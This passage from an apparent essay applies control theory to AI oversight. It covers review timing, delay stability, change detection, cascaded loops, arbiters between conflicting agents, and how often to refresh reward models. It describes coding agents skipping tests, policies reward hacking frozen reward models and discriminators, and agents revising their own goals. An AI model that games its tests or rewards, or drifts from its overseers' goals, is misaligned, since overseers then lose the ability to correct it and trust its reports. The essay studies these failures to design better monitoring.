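Agents can also change gradually, for example as their stored notes accumulate. Suppose the overseer keeps a running average and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new reading. The agent's true rate drifts by v between readings, and each reading has noise with standard deviation σ.

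The average lags behind the drift. Each reading closes a fraction α of the gap, while the drift reopens it by v, so the gap stops growing at v/α. The noise adds a variance of about ασ²/2 when α is small, as it does for any learner with constant steps. Together they give

squared error ≈ (v/α)² + ασ²/2

A larger α reduces the lag but lets in more noise. The error is smallest where its slope with respect to α is zero, which means 2v²/α³ = σ²/2. The best weight is therefore

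α = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

The table applies this to daily readings with σ = 0.5 points.

| Drift per day | Best α | Lag | Noise | Root-mean-square error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 points | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 points | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.121 | 0.148 |

When drift is ten times faster, the best achievable error roughly doubles and the best averaging period (about 1/α readings) falls from 40 days to less than nine.

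Reviewing weekly instead of daily makes v seven times larger. But if each weekly reading covers seven times as many tasks, σ falls by a factor of √7, and in the slow-drift case the best error on review day is still 0.069. When drift is slow, the total number of audits matters more than how the overseer spreads them out.

*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) derives an error of the same form for a broad class of learning problems. It also shows that a learner with a large initial error reaches the best accuracy sooner by starting with large steps and reducing them in stages than by using the best step size throughout.

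More sophisticated averaging would not change how the error grows. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) proves that, over a range of drift speeds, no method beats a well-chosen constant step size by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This holds even for methods that wait for later readings before judging earlier behaviour. The proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the result describes how the error scales but gives little information about its actual size.

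Tracking is harder when errors persist from one reading to the next, as when an auditor misjudges the same kind of task for several days. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, Khodadadian's bound on the squared error roughly doubles. An overseer who doesn't know v or σ can run several averages with different weights and combine them according to how well each predicts a separate set of unbiased checks.

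### Large corrections at long intervals

Suppose the overseer in the strictness model adjusts its settings only at reviews, and the agent settles between reviews. Each review adds K units of strictness per point of excess a. This lowers the agent's settled response by Kc·a, so the excess at the next review is

a_next = (1 − Kc)·a

The excess shrinks only if Kc is between 0 and 2. If Kc is above 1, each correction overshoots, and the excess changes sign from one review to the next.

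Review boards often act on old figures. If each correction uses the previous period's report, the equation becomes

a_next = a − Kc·a_previous

and the loop is stable only if Kc is between 0 and 1. The table shows both cases with c = 1, after a new version of the agent raises the excess from zero to one point.

| K | Excess at successive reviews, current report | Excess at successive reviews, previous period's report |
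| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, 0.32, 0.24 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and so on without end |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.13, 0.06, −0.03 | 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, and growing |

Neither condition includes the review interval. Monthly reviews with K = 1 and quarterly reviews with K = 3 have the same average pace, τ_o = 30 days. With c = 1 and current reports, the monthly overseer removes the excess in one step. The quarterly overseer turns an excess of one point into a shortfall of two, and the swings keep growing until the agent's rate reaches zero. An overseer who reviews rarely and compensates with larger corrections can therefore destabilise the loop.

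When reports are one period old, the loop doesn't overshoot if Kc is at most 1/4. At that value, the excess eventually falls by roughly half at each review. Overseers seldom know c in advance, but they can estimate it from a small trial correction.

### Corrections that arrive late

Delay can destabilise even an overseer who corrects continuously. If the agent settles at once but each correction responds to behaviour from D days earlier, the overseer's equation is

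τ_o ds/dt = a(t − D), with a = d − c·s

The loop is at its stability limit when a swing neither grows nor shrinks. This happens when the delay D is a quarter of the swing's period, so the overseer keeps tightening for a quarter of a period after the excess has gone. Substituting a steady swing with period 4D into the equation gives τ_o = 2cD/π, and the loop is stable only if τ_o is above this value.

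The safety team that reads logs every morning but needs two weeks to change a rule has D = 14 days. With c = 1, it needs τ_o above 8.9 days.

| τ_o | Behaviour with a 14-day delay |
| --- | --- |
| 40 days | settles without swings |
| 30 days | swings, each 2% as large as the one before |
| 10 days | swings, each 84% as large as the one before |
| 8 days | swings that grow |

τ_o has to be at least 2.72cD, or 38 days here, to avoid swings altogether. An agent that takes a day to respond acts much like an extra day of delay, and raises the stability limit from 8.9 to about 9.5 days. Changing the rules in one week instead of two would halve the 8.9-day limit.

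### Detecting a sudden change

Running averages suit gradual drift. For sudden changes, statisticians developed quickest change detection, which aims to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change while keeping false alarms rare. The standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up evidence that a change has happened.

Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the rate of skipped tests has jumped from 2% to 4%. A skipped test is twice as likely under the new rate, so each one adds ln 2, or 0.69, to a running total. A properly tested task is slightly less likely under the new rate, so each one subtracts 0.021. The total can't fall below zero, and the overseer raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The total tends to fall while the true rate is 2%, but climbs by an average of 0.0079 per audit when the rate is 4%.

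Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the formula for the smallest achievable average delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(N) / D_KL

N is the average number of readings between false alarms, and D_KL is the average evidence per reading after the change, here 0.0079. With 100 audits a day and one false alarm a year, the delay is about 13 days. Accepting one false alarm a month shortens it only to 10 days, because the delay grows with the logarithm of N. A jump to 12% provides much more evidence per audit, so a detector set for that change finds it in less than a day.

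The survey also illustrates the trade-off with simulated readings whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th reading. CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings later, which would be two months if the readings were daily. Halving the threshold would have caught the change much sooner, but also caused a false alarm at the 112th reading.

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied this theory within single responses to find the point where a language model starts making things up. If the detector may raise one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of hallucinations, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens for those they caught. Counting the misses, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average,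 so even a successful alarm often comes after the passage is over. The responses averaged about 120 tokens, so this false-alarm rate allows roughly one false alarm per response.

### When the baseline or the judge changes

Change detection compares an agent's current behaviour with an earlier period of normal behaviour, and some agents have no such period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors on models whose performance declined as a conversation grew longer. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes in one study. The decline began with the first turn, before the detectors had any normal behaviour to learn from.

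An alarm can also mean that the old baseline no longer applies. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when this happens, an overseer may need to suspend its earlier calibration and rebuild it on new data.

The judge that scores the agent's work may also change, since many companies use another language model as the judge and its provider may update it without notice. A falling score could then mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. To tell which, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Because the answers never change, a shift in the judge's scores relative to the human ones suggests that the judge has changed.

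The method also controls false alarms from repeated checking. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the overseer runs it once. Li found that running a standard test after every new observation gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. The method instead works like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting stake is at most 5%. An overseer who raises an alarm only at that threshold can therefore check after every observation and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

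In Li's tests, this method identified an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs. When the judge's instructions became stricter, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. If both alarms sound close together, the rule always treats the judge as the cause, so the overseer could miss a real decline that happens at the same time.

### Triggered review

An overseer with a working alarm can review a system when something happens instead of waiting for the next scheduled review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) combines both approaches for hospital systems, with weekly or monthly reviews and extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts in performance and software updates.

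An overseer who reviews only the cases a monitor flags will not learn what the monitor misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends also reviewing a sample of unflagged cases and weighting the results to match the real mix of work. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 tasks, and reviewers find that 300 of these are bad. They also check 950 of the 9,500 unflagged tasks and find 10 bad ones, which implies about 100 in all 9,500. The true failure rate is about 4%, and the monitor catches about three quarters of failures. Without weighting, the reviewers would count 310 failures in 1,450 reviews and report a rate of 21%.

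An overseer can also check more as evidence of a decline builds up. In one version of Li's monitor, a cheap judge scores every answer, and an expensive judge scores a small share that grows with the evidence. This cost 21% to 28% as much as using the expensive judge on every answer. Sending a fixed 30% of answers to the expensive judge cost 43% as much but detected the decline more reliably. The escalating version was also slow to detect the decline, since it rarely uses the expensive judge until some evidence has appeared.

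Control engineers use a similar rule to decide when a controller should act. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a September 2026 survey by Du and Chan, applies it to systems in which a language model sets goals and limits for a fast conventional controller, such as one that steers a vehicle. Here the language model is the slow side. Its settings stay in force between calls, and the system calls it again when conditions differ enough from those at the last call. The survey treats the model's response time as a delay and its mistakes as disturbances.

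Du and Chan then propose a template for stability. It assumes that the fast loop stays within bounds under any bounded disturbance, and that the model's errors rarely exceed a given size. If both hold, the system should stay within a distance of its target that grows with the size of the model's errors and the time between calls. They describe this as "a design template, not a theorem", and identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

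The strictness model provides a simple instance. Suppose a language model sets the strictness at each call and is off by at most e units, while the agent's tendency d drifts by at most v points a day. If the agent settles at once and the calls are T days apart, the excess never goes beyond

c·e + v·T

in either direction. With c = 0.5, e = 2 and v = 0.05, the bound is 2.5 points for calls every 30 days and 1.35 points for weekly calls.

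The bound fails whenever an error exceeds e. If each call independently has a 1% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one in a year is 11% with monthly calls and 41% with weekly calls. But with weekly calls a bad setting lasts a week instead of a month, so the expected share of time spent with a bad setting is 1% on either schedule.

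## Stacking slow control loops on fast ones

Organisations often have more than one layer of oversight. A board might set the tolerated rate of skipped tests once a year, and a safety team might adjust strictness monthly to meet it, while the agent responds within days. Engineers have long stacked control loops this way in chemical plants and power grids, and they have a rule for how far apart the loops' speeds should be.

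### Cascade control

In cascade control, an outer loop sets a target and a faster inner loop adjusts the process to meet it. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) gives the example of a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. A composition controller measures the product and sends a temperature target to a temperature controller. The temperature controller sends a flow target to a flow controller, which moves a valve.

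The inner loops correct local disturbances before they affect the product. If the pressure in the pipe jumps, the flow controller moves the valve and the temperature barely changes. The outer loops also don't have to allow for the valve's uneven response. A valve may respond strongly when it is almost closed and weakly when it is almost fully open, but the flow controller keeps moving it until the measured flow matches the target. The temperature controller only has to set that target, which the inner loop reaches after a short lag.

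### How much faster the inner loop should be

Skogestad's rule is that the outer loop's time constant should be at least 4 times the inner loop's, and preferably 10 times, so ε should be at most 0.25 and preferably 0.1. The control engineer Greg Shinskey recommended the minimum of 4 in 1981. Some textbooks and *Five Rules*, a university course sheet, use 5.

Skogestad gives two reasons for the minimum. First, the inner loop closes 98.2% of the gap to a new target within four of its time constants, so it has practically settled before the outer loop moves again. Second, the two loops together follow the same equation as the strictness model with c = 1, so they oscillate around their resting point when the ratio is below 4.

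Skogestad reports that, in practice, loops start to resonate at ratios of about 3 or less. The equation alone doesn't explain this, because at a ratio of 3 each swing would be only 0.4% as large as the one before. Real loops have lags and delays that the equation omits, which probably account for the difference.

A ratio of 10 leaves room for error, which an overseer needs if they haven't yet measured c. If the inner process responds half as strongly as the designer assumed, the inner loop takes twice as long to settle. This halves the ratio, so a ratio of 10 falls to 5, while a ratio of 4 would fall to 2.

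The drawback is that the ratios multiply. With four layers and a ratio of 10 between neighbours, the slowest is 1,000 times slower than the fastest. Skogestad calculates that if a flow controller has a time constant of 10 seconds, the top loop's is almost three hours. If an agent has a time constant of one day, the three layers above it would have time constants of 10, 100 and 1,000 days. If the developer updated the agent as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the top layer would still be adjusting to a version that the developer had since updated many times. With a ratio of 4, the three time constants would be 4, 16 and 64 days.

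If the inner loop is too slow to meet the rule, Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) advises limiting how fast the outer loop may change its target. Engineers can also design both loops together. Skogestad notes that an outer loop can work even when it is faster than the inner one, but its tuning then depends on the details of the inner loop, and changes in the inner process affect the final output.

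### Power-grid frequency

European power grids run at 50 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). If a power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. Several layers of reserves, each slower than the last, bring it back to 50 Hz.

ACER, the EU's energy regulator, describes containment reserves as the first line of automatic response. Batteries, hydroelectric plants and large consumers begin to react within seconds. EU rules from 2017 require these reserves to be fully active within 30 seconds in continental Europe and 10 seconds in Great Britain. The reserves stop the frequency from falling further but leave it below 50 Hz.

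Automatic restoration reserves then bring the frequency back to its target. They follow instructions from the grid operator and must start within 30 seconds. The association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2018), found that national deadlines for full activation ranged from 2 to 15 minutes. ENTSO-E's *FAT Harmonisation Survey* (2021) gives the common deadline of 5 minutes that replaced them on 18 December 2024. For reserves that operators activate manually, ENTSO-E's *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* gives a deadline of 12.5 minutes.

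| Layer | Response time | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | fully active in 30 seconds (continental Europe) | stops the frequency from moving further away |
| Automatic restoration | starts within 30 seconds, fully active in 5 minutes | returns the frequency to its target |
| Manual restoration | fully active in 12.5 minutes | helps to return it when operators ask |
| Replacement | set by the operator | frees the restoration reserves for the next failure |
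| Time control | no fixed deadline | shifts the frequency target to correct the long-run average |

The deadlines give only a rough idea of the ratios between the loops' time constants. Automatic restoration takes about ten times as long as containment. Manual restoration takes only 2.5 times as long as automatic restoration, but people decide when to use it, so the two don't react to each other automatically.

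Time control is the clearest cascade in the table because it sets the target that the faster layers work towards. It also corrects an error too small for them to detect. Grid operators in continental Europe treat any frequency within 0.05 Hz of the target as normal. But if the frequency averages 49.99 Hz over a day, a clock that counts the grid's cycles loses about 17 seconds. The operators track this accumulated error and move the frequency target slightly to remove it. A slow overseer can correct an agent in the same way when its small daily deviations look harmless but add up.

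### When layers can be analysed apart

Engineers who tune each layer separately assume that they can ignore the other layers for a while. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) justifies this assumption for nearly decomposable systems, whose variables form groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. In the short run, each group settles almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the groups influence one another, but by then each has settled internally, so a single variable can represent it.

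For example, imagine two teams of two coding agents that pick up habits from one another's notes. Each agent's rate of skipped tests moves towards its teammate's at 0.5 per day and towards the other team's average at 0.01 per day.

| Day | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% and 8% | 12% and 20% |
| 5 | both about 4.6% | both about 15.4% |
| 50 | both 7.8% | both 12.2% |

Differences within a team shrink with a time constant of about one day, while the gap between the teams shrinks with a time constant of 50 days. A supervisor of team A can therefore ignore team B for a week, and a supervisor of both teams over a year needs only the two team averages. The reduced model uses the same simplification.

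This depends on the link between the teams staying weak. If both teams began sharing one store of notes, the rate of 0.01 might rise to 0.5. The two time constants would then be 0.67 days and one day, and neither supervisor could ignore the other team. Courtois worked out the approximation error for probability models in 1977, and *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* (1988) extends the method beyond those models.

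### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu consider layers that can change their own design while running. In their framework, an AI agent is part of the controller of a physical system such as a vehicle. The agent is therefore the upper layer, as the overseer is in AI supervision.

Agency here means authority to change the controller during operation. It differs from autonomy, which means acting without outside intervention, so a system with a fixed policy can be fully autonomous and have no agency. Each level includes the powers of the levels below it.

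| Level | What the AI can change while running | Example | Type of system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nothing | follows a fixed control law | fixed |
| 2 | its memory and parameters | adjusts how strongly it steers | varies over time |
| 3 | which preset strategy or tool it uses | calls a route planner when it predicts a large error | switches between modes |
| 4 | how its components connect | inserts a new estimation step before the planner | changes structure |
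| 5 | its goals and overall design | revises its task priorities | changes structure and objectives |

### Why frequent switching is dangerous

At level 3 and above, the system switches between modes. Switching too often can make the system unstable, even if each mode is stable on its own. Dwell time, the time the system spends in one mode before switching again, determines whether this happens.

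Eslami and Yu give each mode its own Lyapunov function, or energy. Within a mode, this energy falls at a rate of at least γ. When the system switches modes, the new mode's function applies, and its value may be up to ν times the old one's. The system converges if the energy falls by more during an average stay in a mode than it rises at a switch.

Adaptation slows this fall. If the AI changes its parameters at a speed of up to ρ, and the energy has a sensitivity L_θ to those changes, the guaranteed rate drops to γ − L_θρ. The condition for stability is then

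τ_a > ln ν / (γ − L_θρ)

where τ_a is the average dwell time and not, as elsewhere, the agent's time constant. Because the condition concerns an average, it allows short bursts of rapid switching.

In the paper's simulated example, γ is 0.609 per second, ν is 2.2 and L_θ is 0.8. Without adaptation, the average dwell time must exceed 1.30 seconds. An adaptation speed of 0.15 raises this minimum to 1.6 seconds, and a speed of 0.6 raises it to 6.1 seconds. Above a speed of about 0.76, the guarantee fails for every dwell time.

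An AI or overseer can enforce a minimum dwell time by using different thresholds for switching in each direction. If an overseer restricts an agent's permissions when the agent's rate of skipped tests reaches 4%, and restores them only when the rate falls to 1%, the rate has to move three percentage points between switches. If it never moves faster than half a point a day, switches are at least six days apart.

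The theorem assumes that all modes share one resting point, which is often false in AI oversight. A vehicle may aim for the same position under either of its controllers, but an agent usually behaves differently under strict and relaxed rules. A long dwell time lets the agent settle after each switch, but its behaviour still moves between two levels as long as the switching continues.

### One budget for every kind of change

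Delay also slows the fall in energy, as do changes to the system's structure and goals. Eslami and Yu combine these effects into one condition:

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ/τ_σ + ln ν_c/τ_c

The terms on the right account for adaptation, changing goals, delay, switching controllers and reconfiguring components. η is the maximum speed at which the goals change, τ̄ is the longest total delay, and τ_σ and τ_c are the average dwell times for controller switches and component reconfigurations. L_d measures how sensitive the energy is to changing goals, and β measures how sensitive it is to delay.

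The simulations used a system with two state variables under two sets of conditions. Each switch changed both the controller and the structure, so a single term covers both. The stable case had an adaptation speed of 0.15, a delay of 0.03 seconds and a dwell time of 4 seconds. The unstable case had a speed of 3.5, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a dwell time of 0.4 seconds.

| | Stable case | Unstable case |
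| --- | --- | --- |
| Available rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching and reconfiguration | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remaining margin | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The state converged in the stable case and diverged in the unstable one. The test is not very demanding, because in the unstable case either adaptation or switching alone would have used more than three times the budget. In separate runs without delay or adaptation, the boundary between stable and unstable dwell times was close to the predicted 1.30 seconds, though the paper reports it as about 1.2 seconds in one place and about 1.35 in another.

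Even in this small system, the constants are hard to get right. Eslami and Yu took γ from the slower mode's matrix alone, but the simulated system also has a delayed feedback term. Including that term with its delay set to zero lowers the mode's decay rate from 0.61 to about 0.10 per second. The margin in the stable case would then be about −0.29, even though the simulation converged. In the printed equations, the adapting parameter responds to the state but doesn't affect it, so the simulations don't test any destabilizing effect of adaptation.

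Like the bound ε*, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for language models. They also leave out ambiguity in language, such as an instruction the AI misreads, and their simulations don't include changing goals.

The budget is still useful as a warning about divided responsibility. In the stable case, 0.217 remains. One team could use almost all of it to adapt faster, another to accept longer delays, or a third to switch more often. If each team separately used the full remainder, together they would exceed the budget by 0.43. Eslami and Yu conclude that the parts of such a system need either a shared budget or a supervisor that regulates them jointly. In AI oversight, different teams often control model updates, review delays and permission changes, so someone has to track their combined effect.

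### Two agents on the same timescale

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, studied what happens when two controllers with conflicting aims share a timescale. They ran two agents on a working 5G system with simulated radio signals. The cell had 51 blocks of capacity to divide between two groups of traffic, called slices.

One agent protected the first slice from delay by adding two blocks to the slice's quota whenever the delay exceeded 18 milliseconds. The other saved energy by lowering the cap on total capacity by two blocks whenever less than 72% of that capacity was in use. Both acted every 5 seconds, and each action took about 7 seconds to show up in the data they used. Neither agent had information about the other.

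A larger quota gives the first slice spare capacity, which the energy agent treats as waste. The energy agent lowers the cap, the delay rises, and the first agent requests more. Because the data are old, each agent also keeps adjusting in the same direction after it has done enough. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that if the agents' combined responses amplify a disturbance, the system enters a lasting cycle. The cycle's size is at least the step size times the number of actions an agent takes before it can observe the effect, which here is 2 × 2 = 4 blocks. They only sketch the proof.

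They then compared four arrangements, with five six-minute runs of each. Traffic rose and fell twice per run.

| Arrangement | Range of the cap after settling | Range during the second traffic cycle | Second slice below its speed target | First slice above its delay limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed quotas, no agents | 0 blocks | 0 blocks | 0.6% of readings | 82.8% |
| Delay agent only | 0 | 0 | 55.0% | 81.7% |
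| Both agents | 8.4 | 2.0 | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Both agents with an arbiter | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3% | 92.9% |

With both agents active, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the second traffic cycle of the five runs. Only one run reached the predicted four blocks, so the experiment is better evidence of a conflict that often recurs than of a permanent cycle. The second slice lost speed for a different reason, because the delay agent alone slowed it more than the two agents did together.

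### How the arbiter stops the cycle

The arbiter is a small program between the agents and the network. Each agent submits a proposed change and its effect, and the arbiter admits the change only if it passes three checks:

- The quotas must still fit under the cap, and the first slice must keep a minimum quota.
- Nobody has changed the same quantity in the last 8 seconds.
- The change must be at least one block.

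If proposals conflict, protecting the first slice's service comes before the second slice's speed, and both come before saving energy.

The 8-second wait is longer than the 7-second delay, so every admitted change is based on data that already reflect earlier changes to the same quantity, and this removes the overshoot. The agents then take turns responding to the current state, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that their changes must stop after a finite number, at a point that satisfies the limits.

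In the experiment, the arbiter cut the cap's movement from 8.4 blocks to 0.4. It rejected 548 proposals, 537 of them because the quotas would no longer have fit under the cap and only 11 because of the dwell time. The result is therefore good evidence for the capacity check but provides little evidence about the dwell time.

The first slice exceeded its delay limit more often with the arbiter than in any other arrangement. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang fixed the quotas at the levels where the arbiter had settled, the delay still exceeded the limit in 87.0% of readings, compared with 92.9% under the arbiter. They do not explain the remaining difference. One remedy they suggest is to let an agent propose a larger quota and a higher cap together. Both agents followed simple rules, and tests with language models or other learned policies remain to be done.

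### Different speeds do not settle a conflict

Separating the agents' speeds might have reduced the overshoot, but it would not have reconciled their aims. Suppose a safety team adds test requirements whenever a coding agent skips tests on more than 2% of tasks. A productivity team considers the agent too slow and grants exemptions whenever the skip rate is below 5%. Both teams work at a 30-day pace, and an exemption cancels a requirement of the same size.

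The rate settles at 3.5%, halfway between the two targets, and looks stable. But the safety team still sees an excess of 1.5 points and the productivity team a shortfall of 1.5 points, so each adds 1.5 units of its own rules every month indefinitely. If the productivity team worked ten times more slowly, the rate would settle at about 2.3%, much closer to the safety team's target, but both sets of rules would still grow.

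A cascade avoids this by giving the teams different jobs. The productivity team could negotiate the tolerated rate with the board once a year, and the safety team alone would adjust the rules to meet it.

### What carries over to AI agents

Some of these methods apply directly to AI oversight. If a rule change takes two weeks to affect the figures, teams that share the rule should wait longer than that between changes. An arbiter can also check an agent's proposals without knowing how the agent works, but it relies on the agent to describe their effects correctly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing the described effects with the actual ones and isolating agents whose descriptions are wrong.

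A cascade's guarantees are harder to transfer to AI supervision because they rest on the inner loop. Du and Chan find that language models in control systems have weaker guarantees the closer they are to the fast loop. LLM4PLC, for example, uses a language model to write controller code that conventional tools verify before anyone runs it, which gives proof-level guarantees. RT-2, a model that controls a robot's movements directly, has essentially none. AI supervision usually puts a language model in the fast layer and the more dependable checks in the slow one, which is the less favourable arrangement.

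A flow controller tracks its target because engineers designed it to keep correcting until the error is gone. An agent's response to a new rule depends on its training and context, so it may be weaker than the overseer expects or go in the wrong direction. For example, each added rule might lengthen the agent's instructions so much that it overlooks more of them. In the strictness model, a response in the wrong direction makes the responsiveness c negative.

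With c = −0.5 and an overseer pace of 30 days, the excess doubles about every 42 days because the overseer keeps adding rules that make the problem worse. With an overseer ten times slower, the excess still doubles about every 14 months. The speed rule only helps if the inner loop moves towards its target, so a trial correction should measure the sign of c as well as its size.

An agent at Eslami and Yu's fifth level can revise its own goals. The outer loop's target is then only one influence on what the agent pursues, and the agent may settle quickly and reliably on a different goal.

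Developers can restore part of the cascade by putting an engineered loop around the agent. For example, the code repository could reject any change without a passing test run. The overseer's requirement would then apply regardless of what the agent had learned, and a new version of the agent would face it from its first task. But like the overseer's log, this safeguard would not catch tests that check nothing.

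## Refreshing the reward while the policy trains

While a language model is in training, its overseer is usually a reward model, and developers choose how often to update the reward model. Some never update it, while others do so after every training step of the policy. Frequent updates give the policy less time to exploit any one mistake in the reward model, but each update uses fewer new labels, and the policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

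### A reward model that never changes

With a frozen reward model, the timescale ratio ε is zero, so the policy has time to settle completely. The reward model is fixed first, like the leader's move in a leader-follower game, but nobody chose it with the policy's adaptation in mind. Training can therefore be stable and still end at responses that score highest only because of errors in the reward model.

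A good test result doesn't rule this out. Developers often test a reward model on responses from the policy as it was before training. Training then moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the test. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, accuracy on the old responses doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new ones.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the large model's score followed a simple formula:

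gain = D·(α − κ·ln D)

D is the square root of the KL distance between the policy and its starting point, and α and κ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at D = e^(α/κ − 1). When D is e times larger than that, and the KL distance is therefore about 7.4 times its value at the peak, the gain is back to zero and the policy is no better than when it started.

An agent trained on a frozen reward model can start to get worse early in training. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained an agent on a frozen model that scored its individual steps. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its reward kept rising. The paper also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose as the agent trained, so comparing them would not have revealed the decline.

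*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a frozen evaluator with one that kept learning. A student model learned to imitate a teacher model using rewards from a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the teacher's responses from the student's. When the discriminator was frozen, the student was hacking the reward after about 300 steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning alongside the student.

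A formula from Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, helps to explain the difference. With enough data, the discriminator's best score for a response y is

r(y) = ln[T(y)/Q(y)] + constant

where T(y) is the probability that the teacher gives this response, and Q(y) is its probability among the student responses in the discriminator's training data. Suppose the teacher answers briefly 80% of the time and at length 20% of the time, and the student does the opposite. Brief answers then score ln 16, or 2.77, more than long ones.

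If the discriminator is frozen, this gap stays at 2.77 no matter how often the student answers briefly. With a KL weight of β, the policy settles at a distribution where each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). At β = 1, the student answers briefly 80% of the time, which matches the teacher. At β = 0.5, it does so 98.5% of the time, and at smaller weights almost always. Updating the discriminator as the student changes would avoid most of this overshoot, because the gap shrinks as the student approaches the teacher.

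Freezing the reward is sometimes harmless. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a frozen reward model on seven tasks. Performance matched that of an ideal comparison agent on five and collapsed where the reward model contained errors. But developers rarely know in advance whether their reward model contains errors that the policy can reach.

### New labels in rounds

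One remedy is to alternate between training the policy and collecting new labels on its latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this. In each round, the current policy gave two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a simulated judge chose the better one. They trained a new reward model on these choices and used it to train the policy for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, the smaller reward models had 70 million, and the judge was a reward model with 7 billion. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

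In the first round, the judge's score fell sharply and turned negative once the policy had moved a KL distance of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance. The gap between the reward model's score and the judge's narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

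Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on the latest 1,000 labels, on 1,000 labels sampled from all rounds, and on every label collected so far. Using every label worked best, and the mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest labels. The advantage of using every label therefore seems to come mostly from having more of them rather than from including old behaviour.

The policy's starting point also mattered. The best runs restarted the policy from its original version in every round. When each round continued from the previous policy, training overoptimised again in the second round, and the judge's average score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues link this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves later training little to learn from. Starting from a blend of old and new policies did better on average but didn't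 rescue the worst runs.

Refreshing the reward model late is not equivalent to refreshing it early, because a better reward model doesn't by itself undo what the policy learned from the old one. The developer may also have to return to an earlier policy, as might be necessary with an agent that can settle into several different responses.

Repeated retraining may not converge either. Wolf and colleagues apply the theory of performative prediction, which guarantees convergence if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. In reinforcement learning, a small change in the reward can make a very different policy optimal, so this condition generally fails.

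The experiment used small models and simulated labels. It shows that refreshing the reward helps, but because every round had 6,000 policy steps, it doesn't show whether refreshing every 600 steps would have helped more.

### An auditor that trains against a policy

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and adds an auditor. The auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good rather than exploitative.

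In the first stage, a separate policy searches for weaknesses in the reward model, and the auditor learns to recognise the exploits it finds. At first, the auditor updates once for every five updates of the searching policy. After 200 steps, it updates only when its average confidence in that policy's recent responses rises above 50%, a sign that it is missing exploits. It also trains on a store of up to 1,000 earlier responses that it found hard to classify, so that it can still recognise old exploits.

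The searching policy trains against a slowly averaged copy of the auditor. At each update, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current auditor, which gives it a time constant of about 200 updates. This is another overseer that uses a fast part to measure and a slow part to guide the policy's training. Beigi and colleagues use the slow part to prevent oscillation.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains with the reward

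reward model's score × A^γ

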